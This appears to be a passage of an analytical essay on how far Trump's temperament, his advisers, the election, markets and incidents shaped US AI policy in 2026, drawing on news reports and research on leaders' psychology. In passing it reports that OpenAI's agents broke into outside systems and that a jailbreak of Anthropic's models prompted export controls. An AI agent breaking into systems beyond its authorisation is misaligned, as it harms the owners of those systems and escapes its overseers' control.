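Trump's temperament could have shaped this accord only through his willingness to accept it and to let executives get so close to him. That willingness matters. Trump's spokesman, Kush Desai, contrasted the president's "open line of communication with tech leaders" with what Desai called Biden's habit of castigating them. Desai was defending his employer, but if he is right, Zuckerberg's draft might not have reached another president.

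Advisers' influence is also hard to separate from that of the leader who chooses them. A president with different friends would hear different advice, so his choice of friends matters even when he simply follows what they suggest. Sacks still has direct access to Trump and co-chairs the president's science council. Its members include Zuckerberg, the investor Marc Andreessen and David Friedberg, who co-hosts a podcast with Sacks.

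A change of advisers under the same president should help to separate the president's influence from the adviser's. LAist's *Trump replaces Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller as chief of staff* (2026) reports that Miller took over from Wiles on November 6. Wiles had directed the departments working on AI for eight months, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes the gap left by the staff changes. If policy depended mostly on her, it should have shifted after she left. In early December the White House still set deadlines for the companies to hire auditors, so the accord at least did not collapse without her. A month is a short test, though, and because the Republicans had just lost Congress, any change in policy could have been due to the election instead.

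The election did affect whom the White House wanted to be seen with. Rowe (2026), in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*, reports that it cancelled the panel only days after Democrats won sweeping victories. Appearing with those executives had become politically riskier that week, though Trump's personality hadn't changed.

Party explains less of Trump's enthusiasm for AI than one might expect. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, a survey conducted in 2022 and 2023, found that Republican officials were somewhat less likely than Democratic ones to expect AI to improve health and the quality of life. So Trump's enthusiasm wasn't simply the established view of Republican officeholders. Since then his position may have become the party's. Basu reports fears inside AI companies that people will come to treat warnings about catastrophe as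 anti-Trump politics. If Trump changes what his party thinks about AI, a study that controls for party will miss part of his influence.

Competition with China explains why American presidents want to stay ahead, but it doesn't determine how they try to do so. Sacks and industry leaders used it to argue that a 90-day review would hold American companies back. Security officials used it to argue for tighter controls on powerful models, and Huang's company has argued that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. A leader who accepts that competition matters most still has to choose among these arguments. Gold points out that Trump's stance in September contrasted even with that of Xi, who faces the same competition.

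Incidents seem to explain the timing of the 2026 changes best. Officials began to consider reviews after Mythos and imposed export controls after the jailbreak, and the accord followed the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems. But incidents don't determine how officials respond. After the jailbreak, officials could have waited for Anthropic's fix instead of forcing its models offline.

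The financial markets probably discouraged stricter measures. Basu reports that Anthropic was preparing to go public and saw a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. With so much money at stake, even a president who personally feared AI would have hesitated to halt its development.

### Is personal rule returning?

Some scholars think individual leaders have become more important in general. The neuroscientist Nicholas Wright, in Engelsberg Ideas' *Why powerful individuals are dominating politics*, claims that powerful individuals have recently gained power relative to institutions in all five of the world's most populous countries. He argues that institutions are designed for normal conditions, so people turn to individual leaders when circumstances change quickly. If he is right, a fast-moving technology like AI should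 favor leaders over agencies. McDermott, in *Trump, Putin, and the return of the "great man" theory*, goes further and argues that individuals can capture states and impose their whims on millions of people.

McDermott's main examples are Putin's invasion of Ukraine and Trump's attack on Venezuela. In both, the leader could give an order that armed forces were ready to carry out. Some AI decisions are similar, such as Trump's instruction to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. But for much of AI policy, somebody has to design tests and work out what the results mean before a leader has anything to order.

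Wright also quotes Trump as saying, when asked about limits on his global power, that only his "own morality" and "own mind" could stop him. This is better evidence of how Trump sees his power than of how much he has, because a defense bill, a court or a fall in the stock market can stop a president whatever he believes.

Different leaders have behaved similarly on AI, which supports the view that structure matters more than a leader's psychology. In 2025 both the Starmer government and the Trump administration renamed their AI testing institutes and dropped the word "safety", though the two leaders had little in common politically or personally. Sunak, Macron and Modi all hosted AI summits, and in each country officials did most of the technical work. This suggests that different leaders respond similarly to the same incentives, especially the wish to attract investment. But governments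 also copy one another, so one unusual leader in a powerful country could make policies look alike elsewhere. British officials, for example, may have had the new American administration in mind when they chose a new name.

Wright's own compromise is that a leader can be very powerful and still leave expert judgments to experts. In the Second World War, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all had powerful leaders but ran the war largely through committees, and Churchill never overruled his military chiefs.

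For AI, the structural explanation seems stronger for the general direction of policy, which most leaders want to keep favorable to growth. Individual leaders probably matter more for particular choices that a short order can carry out, such as allowing sales of one chip model or banning one supplier.

### Do any studies link leaders' traits to AI policy?

There appears to be no study of how the traits of heads of government affect their AI policies. The closest research is the survey of local officials. In its statistical models, expectations about AI varied mainly with education and gender, and less with age and party. Men were more optimistic than women about AI's effects on mental health, quality of life and the economy. The difference between men and women on quality of life (0.26 on the survey's scale) was larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans (0.16). Officials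 with more education worried more about surveillance, but less about AI making a war between great powers more likely.

This shows that officials' personal backgrounds are related to what they expect from AI. But expectations are different from policy choices, and the survey didn't measure temperament or appetite for risk. Its two best predictors would also do little to distinguish American presidents from one another, since every president after Truman has been a man with a college degree.

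There is more research on leaders and nuclear weapons, another technology with great risks. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), the political scientist Jacques Hymans used leaders' speeches to measure how they saw their nation. He argued that leaders who combined fear of a foreign enemy with strong national pride were the most likely to want the bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz, in *When Leaders Matter* (2015), found that leaders who had once been rebels were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. But rebel experience may not be the cause, because former rebels often govern countries with dangerous neighbors or unstable politics.

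Both studies suggest that a leader's psychology or background can affect a technical program. But a decision to build a weapon is more like Truman's choice on the hydrogen bomb than like a rule on testing AI models.

Psychologists have also assessed Trump's personality from a distance, though not to explain his AI policy. Consuelo Thiers reports in RUSI's *Bringing the Leader Back In* that their assessments, some from before he took office, consistently found a strong motive for power, deep distrust of others and a preference for conflict. Earlier research had linked such traits to resisting constraints and valuing loyalty. Trump's dislike of any potential "blocker" and his ban on Anthropic fit this description. An accord that relies on companies to police themselves fits it less well, unless Trump regards their chief executives as allies.

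Thiers also cites a description of Trump as "predictably unpredictable". This may be accurate, but it fits both the order he shelved in May and the order he signed in June, so neither decision tests it. A useful prediction would identify what kind of event or adviser would change his mind. Thiers adds that leaders learn in office, which makes it even harder to predict a second term from a profile written before the first.

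The Strategist's *Inside the minds of power* (2025) is more cautious about such profiles, noting that any assessment of someone a psychologist has never met involves speculation and that leaders rarely act alone. Research on how broad traits such as openness relate to views on foreign policy is still at an early stage. A study of AI would also need to record who proposed each policy, so that it doesn't attribute Zuckerberg's draft to a president's personality.

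### If the inference holds

Policy would probably reverse faster if more of it depended on one person's judgment. An agency can take years to write or undo a regulation, while a president can withdraw an order in a day. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (June 2026) described an industry that had bet on Trump's hands-off approach and was now reeling, with some in it longing for regulation like Biden's. A process that takes years would be useless against a model that is already helping people attack banks, but companies can't plan around rules that may change after a phone call.

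Other governments would have the same problem, because a president might abandon a policy they had copied. Curi (2026) reports in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* that the administration wanted the world to follow its lead on AI while it was divided at home.

Lobbyists would also concentrate on the leader and the few people he listens to. A company that wants to change an agency's rule normally has to submit evidence, which its opponents can answer, and a court may later check whether the agency considered it. A call to the president leaves no such record. It also lets a company harm a competitor by raising a problem with the competitor's product at the right moment. Lobbyists would still target Congress and the states, because they can pass laws. Even Sacks, with his direct access to Trump, supported a campaign operation of more than $100 million to help candidates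 who favored Trump's AI agenda and punish those who wanted tougher rules.

Leaders would also make more choices with little technical information, since few of them could judge whether a jailbreak is serious. A leader can get better information by working more closely with specialists, but the specialists may then become less independent. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's testing center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Test results may now reach the president's aides sooner, but specialists who know what the White House hopes to hear may soften a warning, and a president without technical training is unlikely to notice.
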